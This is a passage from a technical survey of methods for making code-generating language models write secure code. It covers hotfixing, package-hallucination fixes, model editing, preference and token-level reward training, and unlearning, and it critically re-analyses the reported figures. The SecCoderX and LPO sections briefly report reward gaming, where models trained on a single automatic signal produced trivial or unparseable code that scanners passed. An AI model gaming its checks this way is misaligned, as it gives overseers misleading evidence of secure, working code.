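| Vanilla | 3,098 | 3,782 |
| Guided | 1,972 | 5,133 |
| Unlearn | 0 | 0 |
| Dual | 1,753 | 5,165 |

(The paper's comparison of fine-tuning methods gives 5,196 fixes for LoRA with the Dual loss, a small discrepancy that it does not explain.)

Unlearn repeated the fewest bugs of the four, but it destroyed the model's ability to write meaningful code, probably because B has no upper limit. Lowering a token's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the Unlearn loss as much as lowering it from 10% to 1%, so training keeps changing the weights long after the bug has become rare. The fraction in the Dual loss always lies between 0 and 1, so making the bug even rarer improves that loss less and less.

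Most of the improvement over Vanilla comes from restricting the loss to the changed tokens, as He and Vechev also found with SVEN. Also penalising the bug removed another 219 repeats.

### What the hotfix cost

Yang and Lo measured the side effects of the Dual loss with and without a KL penalty:

| CodeGen model | Version | HumanEval pass@100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Base | 16.1% | 29.09 |
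| 350 million | Dual | 14.3% | 41.37 |
| 350 million | Dual with KL | 14.9% | 37.19 |
| 2 billion | Base | 32.9% | 2.90 |
| 2 billion | Dual | 30.4% | 3.94 |
| 2 billion | Dual with KL | 31.1% | 3.83 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Yang and Lo computed it on 10,000 outputs of a larger CodeGen model, as a stand-in for the unpublished training data. Perplexity rose by more than a third on the 2-billion-parameter model, and the KL penalty undid only about a tenth of that rise.

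Yang and Lo found that the drop in pass@100 with the KL penalty was not statistically significant and concluded that hotfixing does not significantly affect whether the code works, but their test was too weak to rule out a real decline. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the fall from 32.9% to 31.1% means that the model solved 51 problems within 100 attempts instead of 54. Even if the hotfixed model gained no problems, it would have to lose six, a ninth of those the base model solved, before an exact test gave a p-value below 0.05. The score fell for both models, with and without the penalty.

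The choice of measure may also hide some of the drop in performance, since SVEN's drop was much clearer at pass@1 than at pass@100. And HumanEval contains only Python problems, so it does not measure how the hotfix affected other Java code.

### Leaked e-mail addresses

Yang and Lo then used the same method to stop the two models from writing e-mail addresses. They started with a public collection of 12,099 code snippets in which people had marked personal data, and kept the 640 that contained an address. They replaced each address with a placeholder, treated the original as the bug and the placeholder as the fix, and trained with LoRA, the Dual loss and the KL penalty. Training the smaller model took five minutes.

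To measure leakage, they sampled 20,000 outputs from each model, prompting it with only the token that marks the start of a text. The smaller model's rate fell from 0.0859 addresses per output to 0.0006, or from about 1,700 addresses in total to 12. The larger model's rate fell from 0.0833 to 0.0017.

That is a large drop in how often the models write addresses unprompted, but weak evidence about leakage. Someone looking for a particular address would prompt the model with the text around it, such as a file's opening comment with the author's name. If that text comes up once in a million outputs, 20,000 random samples have a 2% chance of including it, so sampling would probably miss the leak even if the model always completed the text with the real address. The detector also counts anything that looks like an address, whether or not it belongs to anyone.

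E-mail addresses were also the easiest kind of personal data to test. The detector is right 97.73% of the time when it flags an e-mail address but only 70.94% of the time when it flags a password, so Yang and Lo left passwords out.

### Invented packages

Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python. If a code model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name, upload malware under it and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

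*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) found that 19.7% of the packages named by a range of code models did not exist. The models repeated 58% of the invented names within ten attempts, so an attacker can find out which names to register. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two characters of a real name, so few were typing errors. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) still found rates between 3.63% and 5.02% in five frontier models, and 104 of the invented names were common to all five.

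Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tried to correct two open models by fine-tuning them on 560,000 of the models' own answers, after filtering out the invented packages:

| Model | Invented packages, before | After | HumanEval pass@1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 19.6% | 16.4% |

The DeepSeek model invented far fewer packages after fine-tuning but lost half its ability to solve programming problems. The paper points out that its score after fine-tuning, 25.3%, is still comparable to those of other models of the time, but the loss matters to anyone who chose DeepSeek for programming. Much of the loss probably came from training on answers that were lists of packages rather than programs.

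Looking up relevant real packages and adding them to the prompt does not change the model's weights. This reduced the rate of invented packages to 12.24% for DeepSeek and 13.40% for CodeLlama, which for CodeLlama is nearly as good as fine-tuning. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found a similar benefit, as the average rate for Python fell from 24.7% to 11.5%.

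**Protecting the rest of the answer.** *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to suppress invented package names with less damage to the model's programming. The model answers a prompt, and the method checks every package name in the answer against PyPI. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and applies the ordinary loss to all other tokens to keep them stable. An early version ignored those other tokens, and the model's programming got much worse. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues.

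With this method, the rate for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and its average score on four programming benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. The results were weaker for a 16-billion-parameter model, whose rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13% and whose programming average fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. On the smaller model, reinforcing real names alone or suppressing invented ones alone left the rate at about 12%.

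However, the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training tasks, so the result covers new wording but not new tasks. The smaller model's answers to general instructions also moved a long way from the base model's, although the paper calls the method "surgical". The KL divergence was 0.99 for those answers, 1.42 for questions about packages and 0.08 for code.

*LLM Ghostbusters* measured the rate of invented packages by asking models which packages their code needed or which would be useful. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured benefit of a fix depends on how models are asked. Its method, BOUND, trains a LoRA module of about 731 kilobytes on 50 prompts that often lead to invented packages. In tests on three models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, the invented share of packages recommended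 for new prompts of this kind fell from 44.2% to 15.3% on average. When the same models wrote programs, the invented share of imported packages fell only from 26.2% to 22.8%.

Liu and colleagues also recorded how often the models named any real package, and found that several apparent successes were false. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B invented no packages when writing programs, but it named a real one in only 0.05% of its answers. BOUND's loss includes a term that rewards real names. Without that term, the share of recommendation answers with at least one real package fell from 82.5% to 15.1%.

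All these methods rely on the registry to decide which packages are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before training starts, the name counts as real and the training reinforces it. A check during generation also needs a reliable list of packages, but it can catch every name not on the list. *PackMonitor* (2026) uses such a check to eliminate invented packages without training. Fine-tuning is therefore most useful where people run a model without such a check.

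### Editing one answer at a time

BOUND is an example of model editing, which tries to change how a model handles particular inputs while leaving everything else as it was. The smallest edits change a single neuron. In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called MINT that corrects one wrong token at a time. It works on neurons in the feed-forward layers, each of which adds its own vector r to the model's internal state when it is active. MINT has three steps:

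1. Score the neurons by how much they contributed to the wrong token.
2. Compute the direction d that leads from the wrong token to the right one in the model's internal space.
3. Try a patch on each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, and apply the one that does most to close the gap between the two tokens' probabilities.

The patched vector is

r′ = (r + αd) / (1 + α)

where α is the smallest value that makes the right token as likely as possible. MINT can patch up to five neurons per token, but one was nearly always enough.

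One of the errors was a call to `distance.manhattan()`, which does not exist in the SciPy library. The correct name is `distance.cityblock()`. After the patch, CodeGen also used the correct name when Gu and colleagues reworded the request, and it still used `distance.chebyshev()` for a different kind of distance.

On short Python tasks, MINT raised the share of correct tokens from 81.0% to 93.5% for StarCoder2-3B and from 77.3% to 88.5% for CodeLlama-7B. But Gu and colleagues measured this on the same examples they had patched, so it mainly shows that the edits worked on those examples. In a separate test for side effects, the new token also took over in unrelated prompts where it did not belong, in 5.8% of cases for StarCoder2-3B and 15.6% for CodeGen-2B, which is a lot for a change to one neuron. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes a successor, STAR,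 which is meant to repair more errors with fewer side effects.

The main benchmark for editing code models comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*. Its programming half has 21,055 edits, each of which should make a model write a particular piece of Python code for a given description. The benchmark then checks the edited description, a rewording of it, and similar descriptions for which the output should stay the same. These are the exact-match scores for CodeLlama-7B with three of the six methods:

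| Method | Edited description | Reworded description | Other outputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| FT-L: fine-tunes part of one layer | 4.8% | 0.5% | 68.6% |
| ROME: rewrites one feed-forward matrix | 48.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| GRACE: stores corrections outside the weights | 93.7% | 0.0% | 92.9% |

ROME's edits carried over to many rewordings, but they also changed nearly every unrelated output. GRACE has the opposite problem, because its corrections apply almost only to the exact wording of the edited prompt. It stores the model's internal vector for each edited prompt with a correction, and applies the correction only if a new prompt's vector is close enough. The vector for a reworded prompt was often no closer to the original than the vector for an unrelated one. Li and colleagues added an encoder trained to place rewordings near each other. This version,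 A-GRACE, reached 76.6% on reworded descriptions, averaged over three models.

That improvement did not appear in a test that ran the code, where A-GRACE did no better than GRACE. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) invented changes to Python functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple`, and enforced them when running the programs. They tested seven editing methods on three models with about 7 billion parameters. On new problems that called for a changed function, the share solved within five attempts fell from 100% before the edit to between 62% and 69% with FT-L, GRACE and A-GRACE, and further with the other methods.

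Many of the remaining successes avoided the changed function. CodeLlama with A-GRACE solved 43% of the problems in a stricter subset, 17% by using the changed function correctly and 26% by working around it.

A developer who patches faults as users report them also has to edit the same model many times. When Chhetri and colleagues did this, most combinations of method and model ended up solving almost no problems, including problems unrelated to the edits.

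## Experiments with preferences and rewards

Most of the training described so far makes a model more likely to produce a given correct program, or the corrected part of one. Researchers can also train a model on comparisons between two programs, or on scores for programs it has just written. AI companies use both methods to turn base models into assistants, and since 2024 several groups have adapted them to train models to write secure code. The reported gains in security are large, but in some cases the model's code worked less often after training.

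### Why copying repaired code may be too blunt

The ordinary training loss counts every token, but a repair usually changes only a few. If a repair changes three tokens in a 100-token program, the other 97 terms in the loss are for code that was already correct.

In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on the secure halves of SVEN's 803 pairs and another on the insecure halves, then compared how the weights had changed. In six open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, between 86% and 96% of the weight changes had the same sign in both copies. If training had mainly taught the difference between secure and insecure code, the weights should have moved in opposite directions, so the copies had mostly learned what the two halves have in common.

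SafeCoder's loss, which also makes insecure tokens less likely, reduced the agreement to between 58% and 73%. Localized preference optimisation, explained below, reduced it to between 13% and 21% in four of the models and to about half in the two StarCoder2 models. These results suggest that much of the training goes towards something other than security, but they don't prove that copying fails, since a small difference between two large changes may be enough to alter the output.

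### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the standard way to train a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For secure code, these are the repaired and the insecure program. The loss follows from five steps:

1. Suppose every program y has a hidden quality score, called its reward r(y). A common model of comparisons puts the chance that a judge prefers y⁺ at σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.
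2. The aim is a model p whose programs have a high average reward but which stays close to the base model. Training should therefore maximise the average of r(y) minus β times the KL penalty.
3. The best possible model for that aim is p(y) = p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. It takes the base model's probabilities and boosts programs with a high reward. Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible program.
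4. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p_base(y)) + β log Z.
5. Put this into the formula in step 1. Both programs answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.

The loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺)/p_base(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻)/p_base(y⁻)] )

No separate reward has to be learned, because the change in the model's own probabilities serves as the reward.

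This example uses only the token where the two versions of the database function differ. The base model gives the percent sign a probability of 40% and the quotation mark 60%. At the start of training, p equals p_base, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the percent sign to 70% and lowers the quotation mark to 30%, the loss falls to about 0.25 with β set to 1.

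The size of each training step also depends on how wrong the model still is. In this example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.50 to 0.22 as the model comes to favour the safe version. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting can make a model degenerate, much as the Unlearn loss did in Yang and Lo's hotfixing experiment.

Like SVEN's contrastive loss, this loss depends only on how the two versions compare, so training can reduce it while making the model less likely to write either program.

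### Localized preference optimisation

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, restricted the comparison to the tokens relevant to security. To create training pairs, they collected 534 descriptions of security problems and a list of 75 Python libraries that programmers often use unsafely, then combined these into 10,000 prompts for GPT-4o. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a task, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the difference.

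CodeQL and Bandit still found security problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. GPT-4o then revised its answers using the scanners' reports, which reduced the share to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it only to 9.4% and produced overcomplicated code. A model trained on that code was slightly worse at both security and programming. The final dataset, DiSCo, has 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWEs.

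Training has two stages. The model first learns to write the explanation followed by the secure program. Localized preference optimisation (LPO) then compares the two programs, using masks m⁺ and m⁻ that mark the tokens found in only one version:

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) Σ m⁺ log p(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) Σ m⁻ log p(y⁻)

L_LPO = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ (1 − m⁺) log p(y⁺)

Here |y| is the length of a program in tokens, and the sums run over its tokens. The formula builds on SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that does not compare the model with a base model. The margin γ requires the secure version to score clearly higher than the insecure one. The last term is the ordinary loss on all the unmarked tokens, which helps preserve the rest of the program.

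Hasan and colleagues trained four models with LoRA. These are the shares of insecure programs on SecurityEval, a Python benchmark, where a program counted as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit found any problem in it:

| Model | Base model | SafeCoder | Copying DiSCo's secure code | Direct preference optimisation | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.0% | 50.9% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 20.9% |
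| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 51.7% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 49.8% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 11.4% |

Ordinary preference training was hardly better than copying. The improvement came from the masks, which fits the earlier results for SVEN and hotfixing. Compared with copying, LPO left pass@1 on HumanEval about the same for three models, but Mistral's fell from 37.1% to 28.7%.

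LPO also generalized better than SafeCoder had to weaknesses missing from the training data. Hasan and colleagues removed from DiSCo every CWE that appears in two of their benchmarks and retrained StarCoder2. The retrained model wrote insecure programs 16.6% of the time on SecurityEval, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset.

Removing the last term of the loss made StarCoder2 look even safer, with 8.0% of programs insecure, but its pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. Without that term, models tended to write code that was incoherent or would not parse, and a scanner finds nothing wrong in such code. Hasan and colleagues excluded unparseable programs from their security scores, but they did not test whether the remaining programs did what the security tasks required. CodeQL and Bandit helped both to produce the training data and to grade the results.

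### ProSec: tasks designed to cause mistakes

GPT-4o wrote DiSCo's insecure programs, so they may not contain the mistakes that a smaller model would make. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) instead used the model to be trained to generate both programs in each pair.

Only about 0.7% of the ordinary programming tasks in a standard training set led the model to write code with a detectable weakness. To find more of its mistakes, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe situations in which a given CWE tends to arise, and to combine them with ordinary tasks. For example, a request to print some text might become a request to show a visitor's comment on a web page. The researchers told Claude not to ask for insecure code or mention the weakness. The new tasks produced about 25 times as much vulnerable code as the ordinary ones.

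For each new task, the model being trained wrote several programs and a static analyser picked out the insecure ones. The same model then used the analyser's report to repair them. Models could often fix mistakes they had made themselves. The repaired program became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Xu and colleagues did not simply use the answers that passed the analyser as the preferred ones, because some of those avoided the dangerous operation altogether.

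Training on these pairs alone might teach a model to add security code everywhere, for example by cleaning text for a web page when the program only prints to a terminal. ProSec therefore adds "normal" pairs for the original, harmless task, with the model's ordinary answer as the preferred response and the security-hardened program as the rejected one.

Xu and colleagues trained two models with SimPO and LoRA, once on their own pairs and once on SafeCoder's. They tested them on 694 tasks from CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta that also uses a static analyser:

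| Model | Vulnerable, before | With SafeCoder's data | With ProSec's data | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.57% | 44.72% | 33.47% | 32.39% | 34.15% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.04% | 40.33% | 26.04% | 24.88% | 29.02% |

(The HumanEval scores are averages over several programming languages.)

The paper describes its models as 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than those trained on SafeCoder's data. These figures are relative reductions in vulnerable code. The absolute differences in the table are 11 and 14 percentage points.

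The normal pairs were essential for preserving the model's general programming ability. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of them, the rate of vulnerable code fell to 5.92%, by far the lowest in the paper, but the model's score on a set of ordinary programming problems fell to 15.28%, from 42.8% before any security training. With 30% of the normal pairs, the rate of vulnerable code was 27.54% and the programming score was 42.13%.

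### Rewards for individual tokens

Preference training normally uses a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs during training, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring programs more likely. This lets the model try solutions that aren't in any dataset, but a single score for a whole program doesn't show which part was responsible for it.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, addressed this with a method called SRCode. They took 3,289 code samples from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, and used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to repair them. They controlled the quality with CodeQL and some manual checks. From these samples they built 2,500 tasks in detecting vulnerabilities, repairing them and writing secure code. The model first learns to detect and repair vulnerabilities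 by copying good answers, then learns to write secure code through reinforcement learning.

In that stage, a much larger model with 480 billion parameters acts as the teacher. It reads each new program, lists the tokens that implement a security measure and looks for vulnerabilities. The reward for token t is

r(t) = r_orig(t) + 0.2 if t is on the list + r_global/L if the program is vulnerable

where r_orig comes from an ordinary reward model, r_global is a negative number that depends on how many vulnerabilities there are and how severe, and L is the program's length in tokens. The bonus goes to particular tokens, such as those of a bounds check. The penalty is spread over the whole program, because many vulnerabilities come from a check that is missing, and there is no token to blame for that.

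The main test was the C and C++ part of CWEval, which runs each program against both functional and security tests. These are the joint rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Training | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Copying only | 32.7% |
| Copying, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% |
| Copying, then token-level rewards | 38.5% |

In one task, the model had to write a program that read an array index from text and returned −1 if the index was invalid. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's program checked the index but shut down the whole process when the check failed. With token-level rewards, the program returned −1.

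The result is promising but rests on few tasks. Nearly all of the C and C++ scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the test had 52 tasks, each marked as solved or unsolved. If so, SRCode raised the number solved from 15 to 20, and the apparent harm from ordinary reinforcement learning amounted to one fewer task solved. The gain was also smaller on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where the score rose from 21.2% to 23.1%.

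Quan and colleagues also retested earlier methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where DiSCo lowered the joint rate from 28.9% to 23.1% and SafeCoder lowered it to 19.2%. DiSCo contains only Python, so a test in C and C++ is hard for it. But SafeCoder's data covers both languages, and its joint rate also fell on the Python part of CWEval, from 45.0% to 43.5%.

### SecCoderX: a learned judge of security

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe SecCoderX, a method that replaces the static analyser with a language model trained to spot vulnerabilities. They argue that analysers such as CodeQL are too slow for reinforcement learning, cover too few weaknesses, and often need a complete program that compiles.

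The large published collections of vulnerable code for training detectors don't include the requests that would lead a programmer to write such code. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each vulnerable snippet and invent five or ten software projects in which similar code might occur. For each project, the model then wrote a programming task likely to cause the same weakness, in one of five languages picked at random. For example, a C function that reads a directory name from a settings file and mishandles links between files led to a Python task about creating a folder for the output of an automated build. The full set has about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs.

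The reward model is a version of Qwen3-8B. It was first trained on about 37,000 examples in which GPT-4.1 explained step by step whether some code was vulnerable, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. During SecCoderX's training, the reward model's input includes the CWE that each task is meant to cause, so it can check for that specific weakness.

The judge makes many mistakes. Averaged over four test sets, it caught 81.20% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59.37% of the programs it flagged were really vulnerable. The published scores imply that about half of the programs in each set were vulnerable, which makes it possible to work out how often the judge flagged safe code:

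| Test set | Vulnerable programs flagged | Flags that were correct | Safe programs flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 80.69% | 50.29% | about 80% |
| SVEN | 83.98% | 57.91% | about 61% |
| ProSec | 89.17% | 56.64% | about 68% |
| R2Vul | 70.97% | 72.66% | about 26% |

On PrimeVul, the judge flagged safe and vulnerable programs about equally often, so its verdicts were almost uninformative. It did best on R2Vul, which was also the source of its reinforcement learning data. Flagging every program would give an F1 score, which combines the first two columns, of about 67% on sets like these. The judge averaged 67.90%, which Wu and colleagues point out is slightly higher than GPT-4.1's 66.34%.

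A poor judge can still be useful, because the model writes ten programs for each task and training favours those that score above the group's average. If secure programs pass the judge even slightly more often than insecure ones, the model learns over thousands of tasks to write secure programs more often. Removing the judge's verdict from the reward lowered the share of secure programs by 5.95 percentage points.

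**The reward.** A model rewarded only for security could learn to write nothing, and *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that reinforcement learning on a single automatic signal has indeed produced models that write trivial code. SecCoderX therefore compares each new program with the one that the untrained model wrote for the same task. The reward has four ingredients:

- **Format (f):** 1 if the code is inside the usual code-block markers, otherwise 0.
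- **Security (v):** 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability, otherwise 0.
- **Length (ℓ):** 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 for anything beyond those limits.
- **Structure (s):** a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the original's syntax the new program preserves, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

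They combine as

reward = f + v + ℓ + v · ℓ · (1 + s)

The last term is zero for an insecure program. For a secure program it is a bonus if the length is normal and a penalty if it is not. Here are four examples, all with the right format:

| Program | f | v | ℓ | v · ℓ · (1 + s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, normal length, structure 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure and unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
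| Empty, judged secure, structure 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| Secure, 40% shorter, structure 0.8 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |

The empty program gets the lowest reward, as intended. The last row shows a side effect of the formula, which rewards the vulnerable original more than a secure program that is 40% shorter. Most security repairs add code, so this may rarely matter.

A larger problem is that no part of the reward measures whether the program works. A secure program of normal length whose structure shares nothing with the original still earns 6. Wu and colleagues used length and structure as stand-ins because writing tests for 24,000 tasks would have cost too much. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) measures functionality more directly, giving partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something. However, Bandit found no weaknesses in the paper's small evaluation, so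 the evaluation cannot show whether the security half of the reward had any effect.

### What SecCoderX changed

Wu and colleagues trained three models and compared them with versions trained with SafeCoder and ProSec. Their joint rate counts each secure program as its function score, between 0 and 1, and each insecure program as 0.

| Model | Benchmark | Base model | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
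|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | CyberSecEval | 20.96 | 9.64 | 18.70 | 25.81 |
| | CWEval | 18.96 | 13.56 | 15.60 | 18.07 |
| | Average | 19.96 | 11.60 | 17.15 | 21.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | CyberSecEval | 26.49 | 14.35 | 22.53 | 29.50 |
| | CWEval | 30.39 | 11.80 | 16.44 | 34.31 |
| | Average | 28.44 | 13.08 | 19.49 | 31.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CyberSecEval | 31.98 | 16.06 | 24.34 | 37.32 |
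| | CWEval | 32.91 | 24.99 | 15.96 | 34.31 |
| | Average | 32.45 | 20.53 | 20.15 | 35.82 |

The "approximately 10%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average joint rate rose from 32.45% to 35.82%, an increase of 3.4 percentage points.

The stronger finding is that the older methods lowered the average joint rate of every model. On CyberSecEval, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's security rate rose from 61.53% to similar levels with ProSec (69.25%), SafeCoder (67.93%) and SecCoderX (69.40%). But its function score fell from 54.33% to 25.66% with ProSec and 39.38% with SafeCoder, while it rose slightly to 56.53% with SecCoderX.

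A separate programming test can also fail to detect the damage. ProSec left CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, unchanged at 25.98%. But on CWEval's security tasks, the share of functional tests that the model's programs passed fell from 42.49% to 27.39%.

The comparison is unfair to ProSec on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. ProSec's preference pairs are supposed to come from the model being trained, but Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on the pairs made for CodeLlama because they had no ProSec version of it. This mismatch can't explain ProSec's poor result on CodeLlama.

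The size of SecCoderX's own gain is less certain. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each program's function from 0 to 5. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of these scores by hand and report that the "vast majority" were right, without giving a number. In the paper's results, Gemini rated its own code higher for function (95.14%) than GPT-4.1's (88.11%), but on CWEval, which uses real tests, Gemini scored 35.34% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.74%. Gemini may favour its own code as a judge, or it may have had some unrelated difficulty with CWEval.

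On CWEval alone, the smaller Qwen model improved by 3.9 points and the larger one by 1.4, while CodeLlama's joint rate fell from 18.96% to 18.07%. The base models' scores are consistent with a benchmark of 119 tasks, and each model wrote one program per task, so a change of 1.4 points amounts to fewer than two tasks.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time on the 7-billion-parameter model. Without the length reward, the average joint rate, which is the share of programs that were both secure and working, fell by 2.30 points. Without the structure reward, it rose by 0.54 points, because a higher security rate outweighed a 5.55-point drop in the share of programs that worked.

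Developers who can choose a larger model may gain more from doing so than from SecCoderX training. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with no security training, had an average joint rate of 41.83%, compared with 35.82% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with SecCoderX.

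## Unlearning experiments: licensed code, secrets and outdated functions

SecCoderX and the other preference and reward methods train a model to write better programs in general. Sometimes the problem is a particular piece of text from the training data, such as someone's function, an access key or the name of a function that a library has retired. Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen that text. In experiments on open models with up to 7 billion parameters, unlearning made the models produce such text much less often, but the methods differ widely in how much they damage the models' other abilities. Licensed code poses a further difficulty because reducing copying is not what the licence requires.

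### What licences require

An open-source licence lets anyone reuse code on certain conditions. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute the code to credit its authors and state what they changed. A copyleft licence such as GPL-3.0 also requires them to release derived software under the same licence. The GPL covers the source code of the game Quake, for example. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) points out that a programmer who receives such code from a model without attribution may break the licence unknowingly.

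A test of compliance therefore has to establish whether the model copied and whether it passed on the licence. In LiCoEval, Xu and colleagues counted a completion as strikingly similar to an existing function only if it met four conditions:

- The original function's body has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The two texts score above 0.6 out of 1 on at least one of three similarity measures.
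- They share at least one identical comment.

This standard comes from an experiment with WizardCoder, in which 24 completions met it, all of functions from the model's training data. A second round with two models produced 33 matches, again all from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers judged these matches, and on average each ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33.

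The standard rarely produces false positives, but it probably misses a lot of copying. A model passes if it reproduces a function word for word but leaves out the comments. On the other hand, the benchmark uses functions that at least 16 projects have copied, and a model is more likely to have memorised these than ordinary code.

When a completion met the standard, Xu and colleagues asked the model for the licence. These are the results for four of the 14 models, all from 2024:

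| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Permissive licences named correctly | Copyleft licences named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 2.17% | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.01% | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.12% | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.88% | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |

The scores for permissive licences overstate how well the models identify licences. Apache 2.0 covers about 84% of the benchmark's permissively licensed functions, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would do about as well as GPT-4o. The copyleft results are poor but rest on few cases. All 14 models together produced 25 strikingly similar copies of copyleft functions and named the correct licence for two of them.

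### Why less copying is not compliance

Very few experiments fine-tune a model for licence compliance. *CodeIPPrompt* explored fine-tuning, and filtering tokens during generation, to make models write less licensed code. Xu and colleagues object to its premise that a model should not produce licensed code at all. They argue that open-source authors allow reuse and only ask people to follow the licence terms. The main unlearning experiment on copyrighted code, described below, also aims only to reduce copying. Neither experiment trains a model to name the right licence when it does copy.

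Even if a model copies licensed code half as often, redistributing any of the remaining copies without meeting the licence terms is still a breach. Training against verbatim copies might also teach the model to rename the variables and keep the structure. That would lower a text similarity score, but a court might still treat the result as copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) names two legal tests for non-literal copying. One compares the structure, sequence and organisation of two programs. The other, called Abstraction-Filtration-Comparison, sets aside the parts that copyright does not protect and compares the rest.

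Checks outside the model address licensing more directly. GitHub Copilot can compare its output with public code and block matches. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches the web for the likely origin of generated code and reports its licence. Such a tool depends on accurate licence information online, and people often republish code under the wrong licence.

### Four unlearning losses

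In what follows, y_f is the text the model should forget, x_f is the prompt before it, p is the model being trained, and p_base is the model before unlearning.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards:

L_GA = log p(y_f | x_f)

Training lowers this loss by making the text less likely. The loss has no lower limit, like Yang and Lo's Unlearn loss, which ruined a model in the hotfixing experiment.

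**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on text y_r that the model should keep:

L_GD = log p(y_f | x_f) − log p(y_r | x_r)

The second term repairs some of the damage during training. But the first term still has no limit, and the second repairs only what the retained examples represent, so the result depends on choosing those examples well.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) keeps the half of direct preference optimisation that deals with the rejected answer:

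L_NPO = −log σ( −β log [ p(y_f | x_f) / p_base(y_f | x_f) ] )

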